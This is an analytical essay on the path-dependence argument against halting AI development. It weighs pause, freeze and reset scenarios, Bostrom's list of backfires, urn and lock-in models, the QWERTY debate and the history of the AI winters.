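# Would halting AI development lead to a worse AI industry later? The path-dependence argument

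## What the argument claims and what it assumes

The path-dependence argument is an objection to halting advanced artificial intelligence (AI) development. Its proponents hold that today's AI industry, whatever its faults, is better than the one that would follow a long halt. When work resumed, less careful companies or states might lead, the public might have less influence over developers, and investment might be lower or come from worse sources. A process is path-dependent if its outcome depends on the order of early events as well as on present conditions. If AI development is path-dependent, a long halt changes what kind of industry emerges as well as delaying it. The worse industry could then be hard to leave because of lock-in, a state in which switching even to a better alternative has become too difficult.

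The argument has no single canonical text. Philosophers, bloggers, funders and company heads have each supplied parts of it, often while arguing about something else, and some of them favour a halt in some form.

The dispute is mostly about frontier companies, which train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Few companies can afford the large amount of compute (computing power for training and running models) that this training requires. Some developers keep a model's trained parameters, the numbers that make it work, private and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose parameters are published, so anyone with the hardware can run them and nobody can recall them.

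Development was moving fast in late 2026. In *AI #196*, a weekly survey of AI news, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) listed recent models from OpenAI (Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2) and Google (Gemini Neon). The survey also reported that Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Days later, Anthropic postponed training its next flagship model and OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should surpass humans, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

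### Pause, freeze and reset

People call very different things a "pause", and the argument has force against only some of them.

A pause, in the narrow sense, is a halt of weeks or months after which the same companies resume. For example, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a language model, from November to January. UA.News reported that smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

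A freeze halts all leading developers at once and keeps their relative positions in place. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood that August to a caution flag in Formula 1, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. He added that the AI companies had no formal agreement of this kind.

A reset is a halt so long or disruptive that today's leading companies, teams and investment plans do not survive it intact.

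A reset differs from a pause or a freeze in its carry-over, the share of people, firms, knowledge, equipment and rules that survives a halt. After a pause, nearly everything survives and the same industry resumes. A freeze preserves even the ranking of companies, which is what its critics object to. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported their worry that a slowdown would consolidate the power of the largest companies just as others try to catch up. The industry has much room to come out differently only after a reset, when different people have to rebuild it with different money.

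We can only guess how long a halt has to last before it becomes a reset. In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky (2023) described the halt he would choose if everyone shared his view of the risks. It would be worldwide and backed by regulation, and it would cover training more capable models, developing new algorithms and building specialised chips. He thought it might reasonably last for decades, with interruptions for small steps forward. One reader replied that a halt of more than ten years that included hardware would "effectively dismantle" companies like the chip designer Nvidia and seriously harm the manufacturer TSMC. Another reader doubted this, because if the rules also required monitoring devices inside chips, the present companies might keep their lead by developing them.

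A pause can also turn into a longer halt. Matthew Barnett argued this in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), an essay for an online debate among people worried about AI risk. He pointed to moratoria in other fields that began as temporary and became permanent. Someone who opposes resets may therefore have a reason to distrust pauses too, but the strength of that reason depends on how likely a given pause is to be extended.

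### Three versions

The version about developers runs in four steps.

1. The companies in front today include some that take the dangers of AI seriously.
2. A halt binds those companies most tightly, because they are likelier to obey rules and to respond to criticism.
3. Developers who care less carry on in secret or abroad, or restart sooner.
4. They hold the lead when general development resumes, and they decide how much care goes into the most powerful systems.

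Scott Alexander gave an early, blunt version of the path-dependence argument in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, written when OpenAI was known for GPT-3. He observed that people worried about AI safety had helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so a campaign to shame AI companies would do most harm to those most likely to respond to it. The lead would then pass to companies just behind them, such as Facebook. Government regulation would slow Facebook too, but then the lead might pass to China. He asked whether readers would prefer superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. He admitted that he had made up the dates and recognized that the answer depended heavily on them. If the choice were really between 2030 and 2060, thirty more years of safety research might matter more than who developed the technology.

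Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has reasoned along similar lines. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He also called for slower progress in that essay, so he was rejecting the option of not building AI at all, rather than every kind of delay.

Karnofsky described much the same mechanism, although he wanted a worldwide pause. He feared that campaigning for one would produce a "partial pause" instead, with rules so badly written or full of loopholes that compliance would be effectively voluntary. The people most concerned about the risks would then leave AI development, the less concerned would race ahead, and protective measures would fall further behind. Yet he did not reject every incomplete halt. He thought a US law against training runs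 above a set amount of compute would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at home and none yet abroad, because it would signal to other countries how serious the threat was. He thought it would be bad to have executive orders that were spottily enforced and that the next administration would probably overturn. He had little confidence in either guess. He also disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. These interests are relevant because the mechanism makes the continued leadership of such companies look valuable.

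In these accounts, the damage comes from some developers continuing while others stop, so a halt that bound everyone would not cause it. Even if every developer obeyed, a halt could still do harm, because the careful companies might dissolve during the wait and worse ones might form afterwards. Neither Alexander nor Karnofsky argued for that in these essays, so anyone using the argument against a well-enforced worldwide halt needs other evidence.

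The version about public leverage concerns the power of governments, voters, workers and customers to make AI developers change course. Today this leverage works on a handful of well-known, easily found companies with large data centres, paying customers and, in Anthropic's case since its flotation in November 2026, public shareholders. On this argument, research would move out of public view during a halt while hardware and methods kept improving. Those improvements would build up into an overhang, allowing a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the halt ended. By then many more groups could afford to build advanced AI, fewer of them would have a reputation to protect, and public leverage would reach a smaller part of the field.

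Most of these steps come from Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, part of the same 2023 debate, which Alexander summarised in *Pause For Thought* (2023). She predicted that illegal laboratories would appear inside the pausing countries and train their models on hardware in countries outside the agreement. The researchers least concerned about safety would take jobs with laboratories abroad, perhaps working remotely. Governments outside the agreement would use the halt to try to get ahead. Enforcement would grow harder every year as training hardware became cheaper and smaller, and people would fight over when to end the halt as part of a culture war, with little regard for the state of safety research.

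These are forecasts, and nearly all of them assume that important countries stay out. David Manheim, another participant, answered that most treaties do some good without working perfectly, and that arms control had left the world with fewer nuclear states than it would otherwise have had. Neither had a precedent for a halt in AI itself. Karnofsky noted that even under a universal ban on training, people could often make already trained models more capable with better tools and cheaper forms of tuning. Stolen parameters would therefore remain a danger during a halt, and the same reasoning applies to open-weight models already in circulation.

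The investment version of the argument has the fewest explicit advocates, and its steps come from several sources. A long halt stops companies from selling better models. Investors who paid for future growth then lower their valuations, lenders charge more interest or refuse to lend, and teams and suppliers shrink. When work resumes, money is scarce or comes from whoever is still willing to pay, perhaps an army or a state-owned fund.

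The industry's borrowing makes this somewhat plausible. AI-related debt issues passed $500 billion in 2026, according to *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság. Over three months, the credit spread, the extra interest that lenders demand for risk, rose by 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and by 1.78 points for Oracle. Companies that depend on such lenders could hardly survive several years without growth. A short pause would be less of a threat. Only 27 per cent of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving paid use, and the article concluded that slower development might please shareholders by raising profits.

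It is also unclear why a poorer industry would be worse. People who fear rapid progress would welcome a shortage of capital. The change would be a loss only if it brought in owners with worse intentions or cut safety budgets along with everything else. The worry about safety budgets has some basis because, as Alexander pointed out, the large AI companies pay for safety teams and give them access to the newest models.

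### Bostrom's list and his three kinds of pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, collected fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. Several concern other matters, such as political extremism or a surveillance apparatus that outlives its purpose. Three bear directly on the path-dependence argument:

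- Development continues elsewhere, underground or among "less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states".
- An exemption for national security moves the work from civilian to military hands. Bostrom expects more emphasis on destructive uses, less transparency and democratic oversight, and perhaps less competent efforts to keep AI under control.
- The pause brings on a recession and general pessimism, and people come to see the world as a fight over a fixed stock of resources.

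The shift to less scrupulous actors belongs to the version about developers, and the shift to the military belongs to both that version and the one about public leverage. The recession fits the investment version less closely, because Bostrom's concern there is social conflict, and he does not say that AI companies would later find worse investors. He gives no probabilities, but he calls the possible backfires "many and quite plausible", which is reason to examine a proposal closely but not nearly enough to show that a halt would fail.

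He then distinguishes three kinds of pause by who imposes them. In the first, the leading developer gives up some or all of its lead to take extra precautions. In the second, a government imposes a moratorium on the developers within its borders. The third is a prohibition by international agreement.

Bostrom considers a voluntary delay by the leading developer the least risky option. It needs no new regulator or enforcement regime, and it is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. That also limits how long it can last, and Bostrom judged that nobody could tell who was ahead and that any lead was only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but he sees a greater risk of bureaucracy, of militarisation and of a government turning AI against its own constitution. He thinks a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if a popular movement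 against AI brings it about than if officials impose it for practical reasons.

An international prohibition with good verification and no military exemption could avoid some of the dangers of a national moratorium. But tight enforcement would leave nowhere for development to continue, so the ban might become permanent, while loose enforcement would let development continue in the states least willing to cooperate. Bostrom is more hopeful about a limited arrangement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time and inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle. This would be a freeze, so on his account the halts with the fewest side effects are also the least likely to cause a reset.

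### Five shared assumptions

The three versions differ in what they expect to go wrong, but they rest on the same five assumptions:

1. The present industry landscape (who develops advanced AI, how many developers there are, who owns them and what rules bind them) is better than the likely alternatives.
2. That landscape would last if left alone.
3. A halt would destroy it.
4. The replacement would be worse.
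5. The loss would outweigh the time gained.

A confident case against a long halt needs all five assumptions to hold. Someone who gave each an 80 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would give all five together about a one in three chance. The assumptions are not really independent, and a modest chance of a very bad replacement might still be reason enough for caution about a halt. The calculation only shows how quickly confidence falls when an argument depends on this many assumptions.

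The claim that the present landscape is comparatively good starts from a premise that few people dispute. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) says that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build it and of the societies that govern it. This doesn't show that the people building it now are the right ones, and Amodei runs one of the companies in question. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) describes the same companies as a few unencumbered firms racing for market share and investors' cash, "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". A defender can accept much of this and reply that a bad landscape can still be better than the available alternatives, though someone then has to describe those alternatives.

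The argument assumes that the leading companies will stay safety-minded. Alexander, who argued for keeping such companies in front, doubted that they would. He wrote that Google had been stripping DeepMind of its autonomy and that Anthropic would probably turn to ordinary racing eventually. If competition wears away the leading companies' good qualities anyway, a halt destroys something that was already disappearing, and the industry after a halt should be compared with what it would have become without one.

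Whether a halt would destroy the current AI landscape depends on how much of it would carry over to the industry that follows, which in turn depends on the halt's length and design. The readers who disagreed over Nvidia's fate differed on how much would carry over.

People who make the argument usually expect today's developers to be replaced by a less careful company, a rival state or an army. These predictions assume that politics stays the same while the industry changes. A democracy that halted AI development for years would presumably have done so because its voters were alarmed, and it might write stricter rules for the restart than today's. Karnofsky hoped for something like this when he predicted that an American moratorium would encourage work on enforcement and protection. Better rules could make the overall result an improvement even if the developers were worse.

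The weighing of loss against time lends itself to a little mathematics. In Bostrom's simplest model the chance of catastrophe at launch starts at $p_0$ and falls with safety research, so that after a wait of $t$ years it is $p_0 e^{-rt}$, where $r$ is the rate of progress. Waiting has a cost, because people go on dying of ordinary causes; he assumes that one person in forty dies each year, and that successful superintelligence would cut this to one in 1,400. The wait that gives people now alive the longest expected lives is

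$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}$$

with $m_0 = 1/40$ and $m_1 = 1/1400$. If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a wait of about eight months for a starting risk of 20 per cent, and of a little over nine years for a starting risk of 50 per cent.

This model does not yet account for who builds AI. Suppose that a halt multiplies the risk by $k$ because worse developers take over. The risk after a halt of $t$ years is then $k\,p_0 e^{-rt}$, which is lower than the original risk only if $t$ is greater than $\ln k / r$. If safety progress cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, a successor industry twice as dangerous as the present one cancels about six and a half years of that progress. A twenty-year halt would still leave the risk at roughly a quarter of its original level. At 2 per cent a year, it would take thirty-four years to offset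 the same doubling.

Much therefore depends on how fast safety research progresses during a halt. Barnett listed this research among the benefits of a long halt, along with philosophy, training new people for the field and developing better policy. Belrose expected little from it, because researchers need advanced models to experiment on and, in her view, had pursued unproductive ideas before they had any. Bostrom takes a position between them. He expects moderate progress before the decisive systems exist, very rapid progress in the first weeks or months afterwards, and slower progress from then on. He would therefore move quickly towards the capability and reserve the pause for the brief period before full deployment, when each month of waiting would improve safety the most and the companies that built the systems would still be there to use the time.

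## The typewriter keyboard and a model of starting again

The best-known example of path dependence is the order of the letters on a keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) asked why computers still use a layout that their engineering doesn't require. He answered that small events in the 1870s and 1880s had led to the adoption of a bad layout. The path-dependence argument about AI needs both parts of that answer, that early events shape the outcome and that the outcome is worse than an available alternative. Economists have argued mostly about the second part.

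### How QWERTY won

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Its typebars, the arms that carry the letters, jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes spent six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce the jamming. In 1873 the gun maker Remington took over production, and its mechanics finished the layout. They moved the R into the top row so that salesmen could type TYPE WRITER using only that row.

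This gave QWERTY only a small lead. Remington's typewriter business was close to bankruptcy in 1878, and David estimated that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Some rival machines had no typebars to jam, and their "Ideal" keyboard had the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, enough to spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

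David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and developed from the start on Remington's layout. It created three conditions that together produce lock-in:

- **Technical interrelatedness.** A machine was worth more to an office that could hire people who knew its keyboard, and training was worth more to a typist if many offices had the matching machine.
- **Economies of scale.** Every additional QWERTY typist or machine made the system cheaper for the next user. Economists call this increasing returns: a product becomes more attractive the more people already use it.
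- **Investments that are hard to reverse.** A manufacturer could change its keyboard cheaply, but a trained typist could not easily relearn, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

Railways meet the same conditions. According to the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, new lines have nearly always adopted the track gauge of neighbouring lines, even when engineers preferred another.

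The typists' role affects what happens after a restart. When computers replaced typewriters, many people saw a chance to introduce a better keyboard, as the Library of Congress (2023) recounts in a blog post, but QWERTY remained the standard. People had kept their typing skills even though nearly all the equipment had changed.

### Was QWERTY a mistake?

David's evidence that the industry had chosen badly came from a rival layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, helped design in the 1930s. David reported that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had found large gains from switching to it. The extra speed supposedly repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

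The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was virtually no evidence that Dvorak's keyboard was superior. They retold the story for a general audience in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), where they described tracking down the Navy report at an organisation that promoted Dvorak's keyboard.

The Navy had retrained fourteen typists on Dvorak machines. After 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent. Eighteen others took further training on QWERTY and gained only 28 per cent. But the report calculated the two gains differently. It compared the first test with the last for the Dvorak group, but the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four for the QWERTY group, which hid some of the early improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four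 tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak held the patent on the keyboard and, according to a later investigator, Earle Strong, ran the Navy trial himself.

Strong conducted his own trial for the General Services Administration, a US government agency that was considering a switch to Dvorak. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new layout. He then trained them alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, and the Dvorak group improved more slowly. The government kept QWERTY. Two trials in the 1970s also found little benefit from about 100 hours of retraining. Typists at Western Electric became 2.6 per cent faster, while those at Oregon State University reached at most 97.6 per cent of their former speed.

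The trials were small, and Liebowitz and Margolis were open about wanting to defend markets. Still, their account makes the ten-day figure very hard to believe. The retraining trials tested whether people who already knew QWERTY should switch, so they don't show whether beginners in the 1890s would have done better with a different keyboard.

For the earlier period, Liebowitz and Margolis looked at typing contests. In 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, a rival machine with a different layout. Liebowitz and Margolis took results like this as proof that QWERTY had faced real competition and won on merit. I find the evidence less one-sided.

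 If a rival this fast still disappeared, speed alone probably did not decide the contest.

An industry can arrive at a result by accident without the result being bad. In *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), Neil Kay used probability theory and electronic searches to test stories about QWERTY's origins, and found strong support for the claim that its development was path-dependent. Evidence of harm is scarcer. According to *Battle of the Keys* (2021), by Jane Takes On History, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran laboratory markets in 2009 to see whether people would stay with an inferior product, and found no case in which they did.

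### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separated three claims that people often run together:

1. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone who happens to part their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing by it.
2. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time.
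3. In third-degree path dependence, people take the worse path although someone knew, or could have known, that a better one was available and feasible.

David's claim about QWERTY was of the third degree, while the evidence mostly supports the first.

The argument against halting AI also needs third-degree path dependence. Its proponents claim that we can see in advance that a halt would produce a worse industry, and that we can avoid this by not halting. A first-degree effect would give us a different industry that was no worse. A second-degree effect might lead people to regret the halt decades later, but nobody could use that regret as a reason against halting today. Proponents don't have to be certain, but they do have to show that the expected result is worse on present evidence, and a list of industries in which history mattered doesn't show that.

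Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that third-degree cases are common, because anyone who sees the better path can often profit by moving others onto it. In an example they took from the economist W. Brian Arthur, technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10 and technology B gives only 4. B's payoff rises faster with use, so it is the better choice once more than thirty people adopt it, but adopters who consider only their own immediate payoff all choose A. An owner of B could get people to adopt it by subsidising the first adopters and recovering the money from later ones.

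This remedy has no obvious counterpart for the AI industry as a whole, because nobody owns the industry and most of the people who would benefit from careful developers don't pay them for being careful. So even if markets correct bad keyboards, that gives us little reason to expect them to correct a bad AI industry.

### Arthur's two technologies

Arthur's better-known model shows how chance can decide a competition between two technologies. He circulated it as *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Economists have since applied the idea to other technologies, including nuclear reactor designs. In slightly simplified form, it works like this:

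1. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and each must choose A or B. They cannot wait.
2. Half are of type R, who naturally prefer A, and half are of type S, who naturally prefer B.
3. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ people have already chosen A and B, an S person gets $a_S + g n_A$ from A and $b_S + g n_B$ from B. Here $b_S$ is larger than $a_S$, and $g$ is the value that each earlier adopter adds. The payoffs for R people have the same form, with the preference reversed.
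4. At first everyone follows their natural preference, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each arrival, as if on the toss of a coin.
5. If A's lead grows large enough, even S people choose it. This happens when

$$n_A-n_B>\frac{b_S-a_S}{g}$$

From that point everyone chooses A, and its lead can only grow. B has a corresponding threshold. Arthur proved that the process eventually crosses one of these thresholds, but nobody can tell in advance which.

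Suppose, purely for illustration, that each type values its favourite 4.5 points more than the alternative, and that each earlier adopter adds one point. A lead of five then settles the market. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix, treats the process as a random walk between two barriers. For such a walk, A's chance of winning is its distance from B's barrier divided by the distance between the barriers:

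$$P(\text{A wins})=\frac{x+5}{10}$$

where $x$ is A's current lead. A has a 50 per cent chance when the two are level, 80 per cent when it leads by three, and 100 per cent when it leads by five.

A now stands for an AI industry led by careful companies, and the adopters are the investors, engineers, customers and governments who choose which companies to support. If A leads by three and a halt sets the lead back to zero, A's chance of winning falls from 80 to 50 per cent. If A had already won, the same reset would have lowered its chance from 100 to 50 per cent. The first drop is smaller because A might have lost even without the halt. But a large lead can survive a large shock. If A leads by twenty and the halt wipes out three-quarters of that lead, A still leads by five and wins.

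In his paper, Arthur distinguished fixed standards, such as keyboard layouts, from technologies that change as they spread. This weakens the comparison between QWERTY and AI companies, because companies are more like the second. An AI company can become less cautious while keeping its lead, as Alexander expected.

### Restarting the urn

In Arthur's model, one technology ends up with the whole market. A simpler model, the Pólya urn, allows a lasting mixture, so it may better suit an industry with several developers. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. A ball is drawn at random and put back along with another of the same colour, and this is repeated indefinitely.

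After two draws the urn contains four balls, of which one, two or three are red, each with probability one in three. After three draws there are four possible mixtures, each with probability one in four. The pattern continues, so the final share of red is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Early draws matter most because each new ball is a large part of a small urn. David used a stronger version, with unbounded increasing returns, in which one colour eventually makes up almost the entire urn.

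Each ball represents some influence over AI development, and red balls are the favourable influences. Suppose 80 per cent of the balls are now red. The table shows what happens if a halt leaves different sets of balls in the urn. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Balls at the restart | Average final share of red | Chance of ending below 80% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 red, 1 black | 50% | 80% |
| 8 red, 2 black | 80% | 44% |
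| 4 red, 1 black | 80% | 41% |
| 3 red, 2 black | 60% | 82% |

A completely fresh start does worse than the present four times in five. The path-dependence argument in its simplest form is that if we have been lucky, we should be reluctant to draw again. But a restart from eight red and two black balls still averages 80 per cent red, so the answer depends on how much carries over from the present.

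The last two rows show that the result also depends on which parts of the industry survive. In both, the halt removes five of the ten balls. The average stays at 80 per cent if red and black balls are removed in equal proportion, but drops to 60 per cent if only red balls are removed. The second case resembles the feared outcome in which careful companies obey a halt while careless ones carry on.

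More generally, suppose that a fraction $c$ of the balls at the restart carry over from the old industry in their old proportions, and that the rest are half red and half black. The average final share of red is then $50+30c$ per cent, or 65 per cent if half the balls carry over.

The result depends heavily on two of the assumptions. One is that red stands at 80 per cent, which depends on whether today's landscape is above average. If red stood at 30 per cent, a fresh start would improve on it seven times in ten. The other is that newcomers are as likely to be red as black. Strict new rules might favour red, whereas a military takeover of research might favour black.

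### A break-even rule

The trade-off between a worse landscape and the time gained can also be worked out without assuming how fast safety research progresses. Let $p$ be the risk of catastrophe without a halt. Suppose that the time gained cuts this risk by a fraction $s$, and that the worse landscape then raises the remaining risk by a fraction $h$. The halt increases the overall risk only if

$$p(1-s)(1+h)>p$$

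Dividing by $p$ and rearranging gives

$$h>\frac{s}{1-s}$$

If the time gained cuts the risk by 30 per cent, the worse landscape outweighs the gain only if it raises the remaining risk by more than about 43 per cent. For example, a risk of 20 per cent would fall to 14 per cent, and a 43 per cent increase would bring it back to 20. If the time gained halved the risk, the worse landscape would have to double the remaining risk to cancel the gain. These figures are illustrative too, since nobody has measured $s$ or $h$ for a halt in AI.

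The new landscape might not be worse at all. If the probability that it is worse is $q$, and otherwise it is just as safe as the present one, the condition becomes

$$qh>\frac{s}{1-s}$$

With $s$ still at 30 per cent, the worse landscape would have to raise the risk by more than 54 per cent if $q$ is 80 per cent, and by about 98 per cent if $q$ is 44 per cent. These values of $q$ come from the fresh urn and the urn with eight red and two black balls. The thresholds would be higher if the new landscape might be safer than today's.

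For people who already think the risk is very high, there is also a limit on how much a worse landscape could add to it, because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent without a halt, and the time gained by halting cuts it to 35 per cent. If there is a one in five chance of a worse landscape, that landscape would have to raise the risk from 35 per cent to 110 per cent to cancel the gain, which is impossible.

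The rule may favour halts too much, because it assumes that worse developers would still use the safety research done during the wait. If they used only half of it, so that $s$ fell from 30 to 15 per cent, an 18 per cent increase in risk would cancel the gain. The rule also leaves out the people who would die while waiting for AI's benefits, and any harms from a bad industry short of catastrophe.

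### The reversal test

Some people may defend the present industry mainly because it is the one we have. This would be status quo bias, an unjustified preference for the existing state of affairs. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a check for it in *The Reversal Test* (2006). If someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad, the test is to ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would be good. If they reject both changes, they need to explain why the present value is about right. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

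The pace of AI development is one such quantity. An opponent of halting who thinks slower development would produce a worse industry should be able to say whether faster development would produce a better one. Some would say yes, because careful companies would then build the decisive systems before losing their lead. This answer is consistent, but it commits them to defending acceleration. Those who think any change of pace would make the industry worse have to explain why the present pace, which resulted from competition and available money, happens to be close to ideal.

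Bostrom and Ord also devised a double version of the test. Applied to AI, it might suppose that an earthquake stops the production of advanced chips for ten years, and that different companies lead the industry afterwards. Would someone who opposes a halt then want to shut those companies down to bring back the old leaders? If not, perhaps the old leaders were not so valuable, or perhaps bringing them back would not be worth the disruption. Disruption is a legitimate reason to oppose a halt, but it is a different reason from believing that today's companies are superior.

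The test cannot show that the path-dependence argument is wrong. A defender can meet the test by naming a specific advantage of the present industry, such as the number of companies that people worried about AI helped to found, and arguing that replacements would probably lack it. Whether that explanation is convincing then depends on how those companies behave.

### The mirror argument

Path dependence can also be a reason to halt. If the present industry is heading somewhere bad, letting it grow makes it harder to redirect. Adding one red ball to an urn with one red and one black ball raises the share of red from 50 to 67 per cent, but adding one to an urn with 500 of each raises it to only 50.05 per cent. A rival keyboard had a much better chance in 1880, when few people had learned QWERTY, than in 1900.

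AI shows some signs of this. Ina Schieferdecker's *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that new path dependencies emerge as AI systems take over more of the work of making software, and that control over the means of producing software becomes more important. Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes leading AI research as being in the hands of a few large corporations, supported by banks, investors and government agencies. But Jedlička also expects public reactions to redirect or even reverse AI's course, so his account gives little reason to think the present path is already fixed.

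The mirror argument has to meet the same standard as the original. Its proponents need reason to believe now that the present path is worse than a feasible alternative, and that a halt would make the alternative more likely. A short pause would not make it more likely by itself, because the urn would still contain the same balls when drawing resumed. People who want a halt to change the industry therefore need new rules or a reset, which is what opponents of a long halt fear.

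A more modest case for halting before lock-in doesn't depend on knowing whether the present path is good or bad. Waiting could reveal which path is better while changing course is still practical, and so prevent a second-degree mistake. This works only if the industry stays open to change during the wait, and it may not if developers outside the halt keep building, because they keep adding balls to the urn.

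## The AI winters and the telecoms crash: what happens to investment after a collapse

According to the investment version of the path-dependence argument, AI developers would struggle to raise money after a long halt, or would have to take it from worse sources. The pauses of 2026 were too short to test this, but a long halt can be compared with the AI winters, when AI funding collapsed, and with the telecoms crash of 2001. The AI companies of the 1980s left little equipment of lasting value, while the telecoms companies left cables that others could buy and use.

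### The British cuts of the 1970s

In 1972 the Science Research Council, Britain's main funder of university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. According to *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, the council wanted help deciding which funding requests to support. The council may already have had an answer in mind, because Jon Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) found that it steered Lighthill early on.

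The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) recounts that Lighthill saw real gains in factory automation and in using computers to study the mind and brain. But he thought little of research into AI for its own sake. Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973) published his survey with comments by four other scientists. The government then ended support for AI research at most British universities. In 1974, the US military research agency DARPA cancelled a speech-recognition contract worth $3 million a year.

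These cuts hurt particular laboratories more than the field as a whole. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, argues that no general AI winter happened in the 1970s. Membership of SIGART, a leading association of AI researchers, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. The cuts reduced Britain's share of a growing field, which is what opponents of a national halt fear.

Large-scale funding returned to Britain in 1983 with the £350 million Alvey programme, a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project for advanced computing. In the same year DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative, which would cost $1 billion over a decade. DARPA won over Congress by promising direct military uses, and fear of Japan also helped. This is the best support in AI's own history for the prediction that funders have worse motives after an interruption. But the change in America was smaller than it looks.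 Haigh noted in Communications of the ACM that military agencies had supplied about 80 per cent of federal research and development funding in the 1950s.

### The collapse of expert systems

Much of the new money went into expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from interviews with human specialists. The best known, XCON, worked out how to configure computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1985 investment had reached about $1 billion a year, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026).

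The markets for Lisp machines and expert systems then failed. Companies such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold expensive workstations designed for Lisp, the main programming language of AI. From 1987 buyers turned to general-purpose workstations that did the same work for less, and an industry worth about half a billion dollars soon disappeared. Expert systems declined more slowly, because their problem was the cost of keeping their rules up to date. Few other companies could afford to match DEC, which had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems by 1989, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

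Public funding shrank as well. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its driverless vehicle, the flagship of Strategic Computing, and later redirected its computer research towards faster numerical machines. An unsigned online history, Kube-Dojo's *The Second AI Winter*, reports that DARPA's spending on expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million after a cut in 1989, but these figures need a better source.

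None of the four best-known expert-system companies exists today, though most lasted for years after the crash. The British firm Logica bought Carnegie Group in 1998, Inference Corporation was sold in 1999, and IntelliCorp sold its assets only in 2019. The arms maker Lockheed Martin ended up with the government business of the fourth, Teknowledge. Senator mentions no other sale to a military company, so the feared shift to military companies was the exception among these four.

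Judging by conference attendance, the field as a whole took about 25 years to recover. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that attendance peaked in 1986, bottomed out around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. This slump was uneven too, as South Korean funding for AI rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### Who paid for the 2012 breakthrough

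During the slump, researchers revived neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules that people write. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet in an image-recognition contest. It beat every competitor by a wide margin. The investment boom that followed is still growing.

Several unrelated groups had paid for the work behind AlexNet. AT&T's Bell Labs developed networks that could read handwritten digits, and the US Postal Service supplied training data because it wanted to automate ZIP code reading. By 1996 commercial machines were using the technology to read cheques. Research groups in Toronto, Montreal, New York and Lugano kept improving the methods while the wider field ignored their work. In 2009 Microsoft hosted a speech transcription project in which Hinton and two students matched within months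 a system the company had worked on for over a decade. Video-game players' purchases paid for the chips that AlexNet ran on.

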